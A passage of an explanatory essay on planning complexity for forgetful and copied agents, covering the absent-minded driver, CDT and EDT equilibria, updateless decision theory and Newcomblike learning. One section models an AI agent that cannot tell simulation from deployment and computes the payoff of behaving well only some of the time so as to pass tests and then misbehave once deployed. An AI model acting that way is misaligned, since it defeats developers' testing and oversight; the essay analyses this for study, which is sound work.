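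Experiments could also help if researchers chose the problems before trying any solver on them and reported every failure. The numbers of states, observations and steps would have to grow together, and some problems would have to require agents with a long memory. Sinha and colleagues call for such benchmarks. Each problem would also need a checkable upper bound on the value of any plan, since a high value alone doesn't show how much better another plan could be. If running times grew polynomially while the gap between each plan's value and the bound stayed small, that would be good evidence that problems from the same source are usually easy.

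## How hard is planning for one agent that forgets or is copied?

The agent in an MDP sees the state, and the agent in a POMDP remembers everything it has observed. An agent with imperfect recall forgets earlier observations or actions, or can't tell which of several decision points it is at. Such an agent can face the same difficulties as a team.

Software agents can have imperfect recall for practical reasons. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a driving assistant that takes over when a human driver makes a serious mistake but isn't allowed to store information about the driver. A developer may also run copies of one program on many phones, or test the program in a simulation it can't distinguish from the real world. Each copy has to act without knowing what the others have seen.

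### A team of past and future selves

In the colouring game, a single agent that forgets can face the same problem as a team. Suppose the agent sees the first vertex and names a colour, forgets both, and then sees the second vertex and names a colour for it. Its second answer can depend only on the second vertex, as a teammate's would. The agent therefore needs the same pair of rules as the team, and finding the best pair is NP-hard.

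Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, trace this reading to John Isbell, who in 1957 described the forgetful decision maker as an organization of many agents with the same interests. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, prove that forgetful-agent problems and team problems are equivalent if the agent always knows how many moves came before. A forgetful agent becomes a team if a different team member decides in each situation the agent can recognize. Conversely, one agent can replace a team by making all its decisions and, at each one, forgetting whatever the team member responsible for it wouldn't know.

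Researchers studying imperfect recall usually describe a problem by its game tree, which lists every possible sequence of events. In this format, the threshold question for an agent that never loses count of its moves is NP-complete. The NEXP-completeness of Dec-POMDPs is consistent with this result because a Dec-POMDP's tables can be exponentially smaller than its game tree.

### The absent-minded driver

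An agent that loses count can face the same decision twice in one task without being able to tell. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness and illustrate it with a driver who is planning the trip home from a bar. The first exit from the highway leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The two intersections look the same, and the driver won't remember whether they have already passed one.

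A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. Suppose instead that the driver continues with probability p, with a fresh random choice at each intersection. The chance of getting home is p(1 − p) and the chance of ending up at the motel is p², so the expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the payoff is 4/3. Randomizing therefore beats both deterministic policies.

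Randomizing wouldn't help a team of two drivers who switch places between the intersections. If they continue with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected payoff is 4p₁(1 − p₂) + p₁p₂. For any fixed p₂, this is a straight line in p₁, so either 0 or 1 is a best choice of p₁, and the same is true of p₂ when p₁ is fixed. The team's best plan is for the first driver to continue and the second to exit, which earns 4. The absent-minded driver has to use the same p at both intersections, so the expected payoff is a curve in p that peaks between 0 and 1.

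The random choices also have to be independent. A driver who tosses one coin in the bar and obeys it all night gets an average of 0 and 1. The driver can continue at one intersection and exit at the other only by tossing again at each intersection.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any randomized one unless the agent is absentminded, in which case there are always payoffs for which randomizing is strictly better.

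### What the driver should think at an intersection

Piccione and Rubinstein noticed that the driver may want to abandon the plan on reaching an intersection. Under the plan p = 2/3, the driver always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so 3/5 of visits are to the first. With those odds, a driver who chose a new p for the current intersection and any later one would choose 1/3, although their preferences and information have not changed. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent.

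The conflict disappears if the driver assumes that the current choice affects only the current intersection. At the first intersection, continuing leads to the second, where following the plan is worth 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 4 = 2, while exiting is worth 0. At the second, continuing is worth 1 and exiting is worth 4. The driver's expected payoffs are then

- continue: 3/5 · 2 + 2/5 · 1 = 1.6
- exit: 3/5 · 0 + 2/5 · 4 = 1.6

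The two are equal, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein showed that this works for optimal policies in general. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, later proved a version for what she called memoryless Cartesian environments. In these, each state produces an observation, and the agent's policy π gives a probability for each action based only on the latest observation. The state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state. The expected number of steps is finite, and the agent receives a payoff when the run ends.

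For a given policy, let F(s) be the expected number of visits to state s. Let Q(s, a) be the expected payoff if the agent takes action a in state s this once and follows π from then on. Taylor's local condition is that whenever the policy sometimes takes action a after observation o, that action maximizes

Σ F(s) · Q(s, a),

summed over the states that produce o.

The condition combines two ideas from philosophy. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent evaluates an act by the effects of that act alone, holding its other choices fixed, as Q does. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the agent weights each situation it might be in by how often it expects to be there, as F does. Taylor proved that every ex ante optimal policy, meaning one with the highest expected payoff judged before any observation arrives, satisfies the condition.

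To see why, suppose that a policy sometimes takes action a after observation o, but another action b has a higher sum. Move a small probability ε from a to b. Each visit to a state s that produces o now changes the expected payoff by ε · [Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)]. Over the whole run, the change is

ε · Σ F(s) · [Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)],

plus terms of order ε² for runs in which the agent's behaviour changes more than once. The sum is positive, and for small enough ε it outweighs the other terms. The new policy is therefore better, so the old one wasn't optimal. For the driver, the sum for continuing instead of exiting is exactly the slope 4 − 6p.

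The theorem depends on pairing the right probabilities with the right decision theory. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a fair coin determines whether a woman wakes once (heads) or twice (tails), and she can't remember earlier awakenings. SIA gives tails a probability of 2/3 when she wakes, but some philosophers defend 1/2. Suppose that at each awakening she can pay 1 for a ticket that returns x if the coin landed tails. Judged beforehand, always buying is worth ½ · (−1) + ½ · 2(x − 1), so she should buy when x is above 1.5. Her decision on waking depends on how she reasons:

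| What she assumes about her choice | Tails has probability 2/3 | Tails has probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| It affects only this awakening (CDT) | Buys if x > 1.5 | Buys if x > 2 |
| She makes the same choice at every awakening (EDT) | Buys if x > 1.25 | Buys if x > 1.5 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats an act as evidence about what the agent does in identical situations. Two of the four combinations are consistent with the best plan, and Tewolde and colleagues study both. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends the CDT result to environments with imperfect copies or predictors of the agent, provided that their behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy.

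### Policies that pass the check but are not the best

The converse of Taylor's theorem is false, because a policy can satisfy the local condition and still be far from optimal. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a developer may simulate an AI agent several times before deploying it, and the agent can't tell simulation from deployment.

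Suppose the developer runs a simulation with probability 4/5 and otherwise deploys the agent at once. If the agent behaves well in the simulation, the developer decides in the same way whether to run another, up to a maximum of two. Bad behaviour in a simulation ends the process, and the agent gets 0. Once deployed, the agent gets 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well. If it behaves well with probability g each time, its expected payoff is

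(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²) · (10 − 9g).

An agent that always behaves badly gets an expected payoff of 2. If it behaves well once, there is a 0.8 probability that it is in a simulation, where the good act keeps it in the process and raises its payoff by 2 on average. There is a 0.2 probability that it has already been deployed, where the good act lowers its payoff by 9. The expected gain of 1.6 is smaller than the expected loss of 1.8, so always behaving badly satisfies the local condition. But an agent that behaves well about 55 percent of the time gets 2.43. The local condition only tests one good act by an agent that otherwise behaves badly, and a good act gains more when the agent is likely to pass the next simulation too.

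Tewolde and colleagues call a policy that satisfies the local condition a CDT equilibrium. A policy is an EDT equilibrium if the agent can't gain by changing its response to one observation every time that observation occurs. Always behaving badly is therefore a CDT equilibrium but not an EDT equilibrium.

An EDT equilibrium can also be a poor policy if the agent must coordinate its choices across several observations. In an example from *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an agent goes left or right, forgets which, and then chooses again. It gets 2 for going right twice, 1 for going left twice and 0 otherwise. Going left twice is an EDT equilibrium because changing either choice alone would lower the payoff from 1 to 0. "Both south" was an agent-by-agent optimum for the two robots for the same reason.

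Every ex ante optimal policy is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. Without absentmindedness, the two kinds of equilibrium coincide and correspond to the agent-by-agent optimum of a team.

### The complexity of the three problems

All three problems concern the agent's expected payoff, which is a polynomial in its action probabilities, like the driver's 4p − 3p². An ex ante optimal policy maximizes this polynomial. At a CDT equilibrium, no small change in the probabilities raises the payoff to first order, but the policy may not be a local maximum. The complexity of finding each kind of policy depends on the precision required.

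| What to find | Error may be exponentially small | Error need only be 1/polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Whether some policy reaches a target payoff | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| An EDT equilibrium | PLS-complete if the number of actions per situation is fixed | Polynomial time if the number of actions per situation is fixed |
| A CDT equilibrium | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

PLS contains search problems in which a computer moves to better and better options, out of finitely many, until no improvement is left. A solution always exists, but reaching it this way may take exponentially many steps. CLS is the counterpart for smooth functions, where the computer climbs until the slope is almost zero. Every CLS problem is also in PLS. Theorists believe that the hardest problems in both classes can't be solved in polynomial time but are still easier than NP-complete problems.

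Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved in 1992 that finding the best policy is NP-hard. In 2023 Tewolde and colleagues showed that this remains true when the agent has only one observation and the tree is three moves deep, or when the agent has no absentmindedness and only two actions per situation. Deciding whether a policy can reach a target payoff to within a fixed error below 1/8 of the payoff range is NP-complete. If no error is allowed, the problem is complete for ∃R, the class of problems that amount to deciding whether some real numbers satisfy given polynomial equations and inequalities. That class lies between NP and PSPACE.

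The 2023 paper also proved the CLS result for CDT equilibria, and the 2024 paper proved the PLS result for EDT equilibria. If the number of actions is unlimited, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an EDT equilibrium even at the coarser precision, unless randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time on average.

The difference is clearest when checking a given policy. To test whether it is a CDT equilibrium, a computer calculates F and Q in two passes through the tree and compares the actions at each observation. Confirming that it is the best policy can be far harder. Suppose the agent in the forgetful colouring game can accept a payment slightly below 1 instead of playing. It plans to take the payment, and to answer "red" every time if it ever plays. Playing would then win only half the time, and changing a colour makes no difference while the agent isn't playing,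 so no single self would gain by deviating.

Whether this plan is best depends on the graph. On the complete graph with four vertices, the best colouring rules win with probability 11/12, so taking a payment of 0.95 is better. On a triangle, the agent can win every time, so it should play. For a large graph, with a payment close enough to 1, confirming that the plan is optimal means proving that no 3-colouring exists.

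### Choosing a small controller

An engineer can limit an agent's memory to try to make planning easier. With the usual cap on the horizon, restricting a deterministic POMDP policy to the latest observation lowers the complexity of planning from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete.

Randomized policies can do better than deterministic ones of the same size, as the driver's did, but finding the best one is still hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2012) studies the extreme case of a "blind" controller, which observes and remembers nothing and draws its action from the same probability distribution at every step. Finding the best randomized blind controller is NP-hard, although the best deterministic one is easy to find because it repeats a single action and a computer can try them all.

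Their proof uses a graph in which every vertex has three neighbours. At each step the agent names a vertex, and it receives a penalty if that vertex is the same as the last one or adjacent to it. The total penalty, apart from a fixed amount for the starting state, is proportional to the chance that two independent draws give identical or adjacent vertices.

On a graph made of the corners and edges of a cube, an agent that always names the same corner is penalized at every step. If it picks equally among all eight corners, the chance of a penalty is 4/8, since each corner clashes with itself and its three neighbours. If it picks equally among four corners with no edge between them, the chance is 1/4. In a theorem published in 1965, Motzkin and Straus showed that the lowest possible chance for any graph is 1 divided by the size of the largest set of vertices with no two adjacent. Finding the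 best controller therefore gives the size of that set, which is NP-hard to compute.

Picking each of the eight corners with equal probability also satisfies Taylor's local condition. The chance of a clash with the agent's previous or next choice is 1/2 whichever corner it picks at one step, so no single change helps. The Dec-POMDP planner of Sinha and colleagues has the same kind of local guarantee.

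Vlassis and colleagues show that the randomized problem is in PSPACE, but they do not show that it is in NP. The best probabilities can involve square roots, so deciding whether a controller can meet a target cost may require comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, and nobody knew whether that comparison was in NP. They also identify an easy special case, in which each action is as likely to take the agent from state s to state s' as from s' to s, and each state's cost is proportional to the negative of its starting probability. Some deterministic blind controller is then optimal.

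### How much the agent forgets

Some kinds of forgetting do little harm. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) notes that in problems with A-loss recall, where the agent forgets only its own actions, a computer can find the best policy against fixed opponents in polynomial time. An agent with a deterministic plan can work out its past actions from the plan, so it loses nothing by forgetting them. The left-right example is of this kind, so its best policy is easy to find, although an agent that considers one choice at a time may still get stuck on "left, left".

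Forgetting observations is more costly. Carminati and colleagues measure it with a number k, which counts the private situations the agent could most recently have been in, given only the information it never forgets. They turn a problem without absentmindedness into an equivalent one for an agent that remembers everything, with a graph of at most

N · (b + 1)^(k+1)

edges, where N is the number of nodes in the original tree and b is the largest number of actions in any situation. For a small poker game with 8,401 nodes and k = 16, the team's graph has 15.6 million edges. For a larger one with 1.3 million nodes and k = 4, it has only 4.2 million.

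Carminati and colleagues also proved that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no algorithm finds the best policy in time 2^o(k) times a polynomial in the input size. That lower bound has been unsupported since October 2026, but the algorithm and the NP-hardness result don't depend on the hypothesis.

Experiments suggest that local methods often find good policies anyway. In a 2026 paper, Tewolde and colleagues tested several on 61 problems, including simulation tests, searches under privacy rules and randomly generated trees. Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best policy if it finishes, finished on only 28 percent of the problems. One local method came within a small tolerance of a CDT equilibrium on 98 percent. In the paper's main comparison, the local methods found the best policy on every problem Gurobi had solved.

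Local methods don't always find the best policy. On a random problem with about 42,000 nodes, Gurobi found a policy worth 0.69 before its time ran out, while the best local method's typical result was 0.65. Tewolde and colleagues constructed a problem in which all their local methods stop at a CDT equilibrium that can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

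## What changes when the environment reacts to the agent's whole policy?

A forgetful agent's environment still responds only to actions the agent takes. Some environments also respond to what an agent would do in situations that never come up. This can happen when someone can predict the agent, perhaps by reading its source code or running a copy of it.

The standard example is counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $10. On heads, it pays the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed tails. Should the agent pay?

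If the predictor never makes a mistake, an agent whose policy is to pay can expect

½ · 100 − ½ · 10 = 45 dollars

before the toss, while an agent that refuses can expect nothing. Paying is therefore the ex ante optimal policy. Once the coin has landed tails, though, the $100 is out of reach and paying only costs $10. An agent that updates on what it has seen, and then looks for the best outcome from there, refuses.

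Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose it predicts correctly with probability q, whichever policy the agent has. When the coin lands heads, an agent that pays gets the $100 with probability q, and an agent that refuses gets it with probability 1 − q. Paying is better by an average of 50(2q − 1) − 5 dollars, which is positive when q is above 0.55.

### Environments that look at the policy

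*UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a series of posts about decision theory for agents with limited computation, uses a general model of such problems. A policy-dependent environment is a function e that takes a policy π and a history h and gives a probability for each possible next observation. The agent acts after every history shorter than the horizon, including the empty one. A utility function scores the completed history, and the best policy has the highest expected utility.

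In this model, an ordinary POMDP is an environment e that must respond identically after h to any two policies that take the same actions along h. A policy-dependent environment can respond differently to two such policies. In counterfactual mugging, for example, what follows "heads" depends on the action that π prescribes after "tails".

The restriction is what makes it safe to update. Suppose an agent observes x with probability P(x), takes the action g(x), and receives f(x, g(x)). Then

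max over g of Σ P(x) · f(x, g(x)) = Σ P(x) · [max over y of f(x, y)],

so the agent can wait for x and then choose the best action y. The equation can fail if the payoff after x also depends on what g prescribes elsewhere, as it does in counterfactual mugging. It can also fail if P(x) itself depends on g.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give an example of the second kind. A researcher can predict what a wealthy AI agent will do, and has written a computer virus that would cost each of them $150 million. Once the researcher releases the virus, the agent can stop it only by paying $100 million. The researcher is cautious and releases the virus only if the agent is almost certain to pay. An agent that considers its options after the release will pay, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher predicts this and releases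 the virus. If the agent's policy is to refuse, the researcher never releases the virus and the agent loses nothing. Refusing is therefore the best policy because of what the agent would do after a release, even though the release never happens.

Soares and Fallenstein call this way of choosing "policy selection". They trace it to philosophical work by David Gauthier in 1994 and by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in 2004. A policy selector can always choose to behave like an agent that updates, so it never does worse than that agent when judged beforehand. This assumes it can find the best policy, which may take far more computation.

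### Choosing an action or choosing a policy

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent should follow the policy that is optimal ex ante. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister gives short formal definitions of UDT's two versions.

- In UDT 1.0, an agent that receives input X returns the output Y with the highest value of Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E).
- In UDT 1.1, the agent first finds the mapping f from inputs to outputs with the highest value of Σ M(f, E) · U(E). It then returns f(X).

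Here E ranges over the ways the world might go, and U(E) is the utility of each. M is the probability the agent assigns to E, supposing that it returns Y on input X or that it follows f. Both sums include possibilities that the input has ruled out. Version 1.0 therefore already pays in counterfactual mugging, where the agent makes only one choice and the sum still includes the case where the coin lands heads.

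Dai later found a problem that version 1.0 doesn't reliably solve. Somebody copies the agent and labels the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own label and chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each copy gets $10 if the choices differ and nothing otherwise.

Under version 1.0, copy 1 has to work out what choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice. If it assumes the copies choose alike, A and B are both worth nothing, and if it assumes they choose differently, both are worth $10, so the options are tied either way. Both copies run the same program, so if that program breaks ties alphabetically, both choose A and get nothing.

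Version 1.1 compares four mappings. "A for both labels" and "B for both labels" earn nothing, while the two mixed mappings earn $10 per copy. The mixed mappings are also tied, but now the same tie-breaking rule helps because it leads both copies to choose the same mapping, say "A for label 1, B for label 2". Each copy then takes the action listed for its own label.

This is a team decision problem. The copies are the team members, the labels are their observations, and the team succeeds if f(1) ≠ f(2). It is also a colouring problem with two vertices, one edge and two colours. Finding the best policy becomes NP-hard, as in the colouring game, when there is one copy for each vertex of a larger graph, three colours, and a reward only if no two neighbours have the same colour.

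Whether version 1.0 fails on Dai's example depends on M, which the theory leaves open. If M includes the assumption that copy 1 will choose A and copy 2 will choose B, each copy chooses accordingly and both get paid. But then whoever wrote M has already solved the coordination problem. So the claim that version 1.0 fails is an informal claim about what M can reasonably be expected to contain.

Two copies can correctly predict each other and still miss the best outcome. Suppose one mixed mapping paid $10 per copy and the other only $6. If both copies expected the $6 mapping, then like the two robots that both went south, they would be stuck at an agent-by-agent optimum, where neither can gain by switching alone.

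Any policy-dependent environment can be treated as a team decision problem with one team member for each history. With two possible observations and a horizon of 5, there are 31 members. The team's payoff can be any function of their 31 choices. For example, the environment can give each policy π an expected utility v(π) between 0 and 1 by making the first observation 1 with probability v(π) and 0 otherwise, with utility equal to that observation.

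### The cost of trying every policy

With two actions and two observations, there are 2^31 policies at horizon 5, or about two billion. At horizon 10 there are 2^1023, or about 9 × 10^307. A computer that evaluated a billion policies per second would need about two seconds for horizon 5 and almost 300 years for horizon 6.

A POMDP of the same size has just as many policies, but its planner can choose the action at each history separately. That method fails when the environment reacts to the whole policy, because the value of an action at one history may depend on the policy's actions at all the others.

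Diffractor argues that there is no general shortcut for finding a good policy. For any policy, there could be an environment that gives a good outcome to an agent with exactly that policy and a terrible outcome to every other agent. Changing a single action at a single history, even a history that never occurs, would then lead to the terrible outcome. A planner in such an environment can't use the values of other policies to find the good one.

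This argument is informal, but it becomes a theorem if the planner can learn about the environment only by submitting policies and seeing how much reward each one earns. Suppose one of N policies, drawn at random, earns 1 and the rest earn 0. Then k tests find the good policy with probability at most k/N, however the planner chooses them. At horizon 6, a billion tests succeed with a probability of about one in nine billion.

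The theorem doesn't cover a planner that can read a description of the environment. If the description includes the rewarded policy, the planner can copy that policy.

### How long is the description?

Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input, so the comparison with Dec-POMDPs depends on how somebody writes the environment down.

The most direct way to describe such an environment is a full table with an entry for every policy and every history. At horizon 5, the table has 31 · 2^31 entries, or about 67 billion, each giving the probability that the next observation is 1. Evaluating one policy requires only its 31 entries and the 32 possible completed histories, so trying every policy takes little more than one pass through the table. The running time is doubly exponential in the horizon but roughly linear in the length of the input, so the problem is in P in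 this format.

Diffractor makes the related point that an agent that starts with such a table already has an enormous amount of information about its environment, and that UDT 1.1 doesn't explain where the information came from.

The tables of a Dec-POMDP are much smaller and don't grow with the horizon. The NEXP-completeness theorem is about the gap between this short description and the huge set of policies. A comparable theorem for policy-dependent environments also needs a short description of the environment.

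One natural way to represent the environment is as a short program that receives the current history and some random bits, may look up what the policy prescribes at a few histories, and then produces the next observation. A predictor that simulates the agent in a few hypothetical situations is an example. Suppose the program runs in polynomial time, the horizon is no greater than the program's length, and policies are deterministic. Deciding whether some policy reaches a given expected utility is then NEXP-complete, and there is a short proof using the tiling problem.

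- **The problem is in NEXP.** As with Dec-POMDPs, a computer can guess a policy and check it in exponential time, here by running through all histories and all random bits.
- **The problem is NEXP-hard.** Let the actions be tile types, and let histories of 40 observations be the addresses of cells on the board with a trillion cells. The program picks a random cell and one of its neighbours, looks up which tiles the policy would name at those two addresses, and pays 1 if the tiles obey the rules, including the rule for the corner. Some policy earns 1 for certain exactly when a consistent tiling exists.

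This proof is much simpler than the one for Dec-POMDPs, where the environment has to test whether two agents are using the same tiling. Here there is a single policy, which assigns only one tile to each address. The program also never has to show the agent an address, because it only looks up what the agent would do if given that address.

Settling for a nearly optimal policy doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case. The 1991 theorem about two provers has an equivalent version in which a verifier spot-checks one exponentially long written proof. A policy can serve as that proof and the environment as the verifier. If the statement being proved is true, the best policy has value 1. If it is false, every policy fails the check with at least some constant probability, and the environment can repeat the check with new random bits until the best value is below 0.01. It is NEXP-hard to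 tell whether the best value is 1 or below 0.01.

Diffractor's conclusion holds for planners that can only test policies, but not for planners that have the full table. For short programs, no general polynomial-time method exists, because P ≠ NEXP.

### What trial and error can find

Like a planner that can only test policies, a learner in an unrestricted policy-dependent environment may learn nothing about other policies from its experience with one. Some environments are much easier to learn in, and researchers have studied how standard learning algorithms behave in them.

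*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) defines a Newcomblike decision process as an MDP whose transition probabilities and rewards may also depend on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses actions in each state. The paper's practical example is a self-driving car that is tested by having it drive carefully on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which days those are, so the test may show that careful driving works better. But once many such cars are on the road and people know that they are careful, drivers may start to cut in front of them.

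The name comes from Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box with a small sum inside. A predictor has put a large sum in the opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave the transparent one. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, the small sum is 5 and the large one is 10. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, the predictor fills it with probability p. The expected rewards are then

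- opaque box only: 10p
- both boxes: 10p + 5
- the policy as a whole: p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

Taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one at every value of p, but the policy's value is highest at p = 1, where the agent never takes both.

A value-based learner estimates how much reward follows each action in each state, and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. In Newcomb's problem, it learns that taking both boxes earns more than taking one, so it takes both more and more often. As p falls, both estimates fall, but the difference between them remains. If the learner settles on a policy, it earns 5 instead of 10.

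Bell and colleagues prove a general theorem that explains this. They call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it ever takes is a best action given how the environment responds to that policy. If a learner in the long run picks the actions it estimates to be best, and its estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles, then any policy it converges to is strongly ratifiable in the states it keeps visiting. Otherwise, the learner would eventually estimate that another action was better and switch to it. Common algorithms such as Q-learning meet the condition on estimates if they keep trying every action, their learning rates are suitable, and the environment responds continuously to the policy.

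A learner that stops experimenting can settle on a wider range of behaviors. For example, if it no longer tries taking both boxes, it may never discover that doing so looks better, so it can keep taking one box.

This result is compatible with Taylor's theorem, under which every ex ante optimal policy passes a similar local test, because the two tests cover different situations. The learner's estimates cover only the real choices, while Taylor's agent considers every situation in which its program might be running, including the predictor's simulation. Taking one box raises the final reward by 10 in the simulation and lowers it by 5 in the real choice, so taking one box is better if both situations get equal weight.

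Ratifiable policies can be good, bad or impossible to reach. Suppose an agent plays against an opponent who always uses the agent's own policy. They get 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. "Always a", "always b" and choosing a one third of the time are all ratifiable. A learner may therefore settle on "always b" and get half the available reward, just as a team can stop at a poor agent-by-agent optimum.

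In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death waits in the one that the traveller's policy makes likely. The best policy is to choose each city half the time, and this is also the only ratifiable policy. A learner that always gives one action nearly all the probability, and experiments less and less, can't converge to this even split. Since no other policy is ratifiable, the learner doesn't converge at all.

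Learners that can mix evenly may fail too. A common type, called softmax, gives higher probabilities to actions with higher estimates and gradually becomes less random. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which the even mixture is again the only ratifiable policy, but the rewards near it push the learner away. They prove that a softmax learner almost surely never settles on that mixture.

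Experiments were more encouraging for a variant of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo still earns 5. The best policy in this variant is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Bell and colleagues found that the softmax learner reliably learned this policy if its randomness decreased slowly enough. They ran at least 20,000 simulations for each rate of decrease.

The learners seemed to keep cycling in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win scores 1, a loss scores −10, and the opponent copies the learner's probabilities. The plots show five runs of each of two learners, and one learner's swings grew longer over time. Bell and colleagues conjecture that the learners never settle in this game but have not proved it.

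### An agent that compares policies

These failures come from assigning values to actions. An agent that assigns values to whole policies can avoid them if it has enough compute for the search. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to make decisions when an agent can't express its uncertainty as a single probability distribution. Their agent keeps a set of hypotheses, scores each policy by its expected reward under the least favourable hypothesis, and picks the policy with the highest score.

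Their version of Newcomb's problem has 1 in the transparent box and either 10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor's accuracy α ranges from 0.5, which is pure guessing, to 1. An agent that takes only the opaque box with probability p gets an expected reward of

10 · [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p).

The expected reward rises with p, the probability of taking one box, when the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55. The threshold is the same in counterfactual mugging, where the stakes also have a ratio of ten to one. With α = 0.9, taking one box earns 9 on average and taking both earns 2. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy both above and below the threshold.

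The test shows little about learning, because the researchers gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The agent had no competing hypotheses, so its worst-case rule played no part. Any agent that compared policies by their expected reward would have made the same choices.

Aryal and colleagues tested learning and the worst-case rule in a different problem, where the environment doesn't react to the policy. One arm of a slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, pulling the better arm can also lose the agent 1,000. The table compares the infra-Bayesian agent with a standard Bayesian agent that always picks the arm with the higher expected reward. Regret is the expected reward lost relative to the best policy for the true world.

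| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with badly wrong expectations, but no better than one with correct expectations. When nearly all worlds were safe, its caution reduced its reward by as much as pulling the worse arm 99 times would have.

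The program handles only problems with a single state, finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses. It also searches a grid of policies, which is easy in Newcomb's problem because one probability describes the policy. If the grid allows eleven values for each probability, it contains 11 policies for Newcomb's problem but about 2 × 10^32 for a two-action problem with 31 histories at horizon 5.

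## Which assumptions make policy-dependent environments manageable?

A planner that can only test policies cannot do well in every environment that reacts to its whole policy. Diffractor compares this to learning theory, where learning an arbitrary yes/no property of n-bit strings requires seeing nearly all the strings, but many restricted families of properties can be learned from only polynomially many examples. Diffractor therefore looks for a restricted family of policy-dependent environments, and an algorithm that finds good policies in them, even if it misses the best one.

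### When each decision has its own effect

Suppose a bank can predict how an agent would behave. After borrowing, the agent might face any of ten situations, and in situation k it would repay with probability p_k, randomizing independently each time. A lenient bank picks one situation at random and lends if it predicts repayment there. The chance of a loan is then the average of the ten probabilities, so raising p₁ from 0 to 1 increases that chance by 0.1, whatever the agent would do in the other nine situations.

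A strict bank lends only if it predicts repayment in all ten situations. The chance of a loan is now the product of the ten probabilities. Raising p₁ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to that chance if the agent always repays in the other nine situations, but only 0.002 if it repays half the time in each. How much situation 1 matters therefore depends on the rest of the policy.

The lenient bank's rule is affine, which means that it is a weighted sum plus a constant. A policy-dependent environment is locally affine if, after every history h, the probability of each next observation is an affine function of the policy's action probabilities. With two actions and two observations, this gives

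Pr(next observation is 1 | h, π) = c_h + Σ_k m_h(k) · p_k,

where k runs over all histories, p_k is the probability of action 1 at k, and the environment fixes the numbers c_h and m_h(k). In counterfactual mugging, for instance, the chance of receiving $100 after heads equals the probability of paying after tails. One coefficient is therefore 1 and the others are 0.

An affine environment has a much shorter description than a general one. By Diffractor's formulas, a general environment with horizon n takes about |O| · |O|^n · |A|^(|O|^n) numbers to describe, because it has a separate entry for every policy. A locally affine one takes about |A| · |O|^(2n+1), because it only has to specify how the action at each history affects what follows every other history. The sizes for two actions and two observations are as follows.

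| Environment | Horizon 5 | Horizon 10 |
|---|---|---|
| General | 2.7 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^311 |
| Locally affine | 4,096 | 4.2 million |

The formulas give rounded-up counts. At horizon 5, the affine case requires exactly 31 · 32 = 992 numbers, compared with about 67 billion in the general case.

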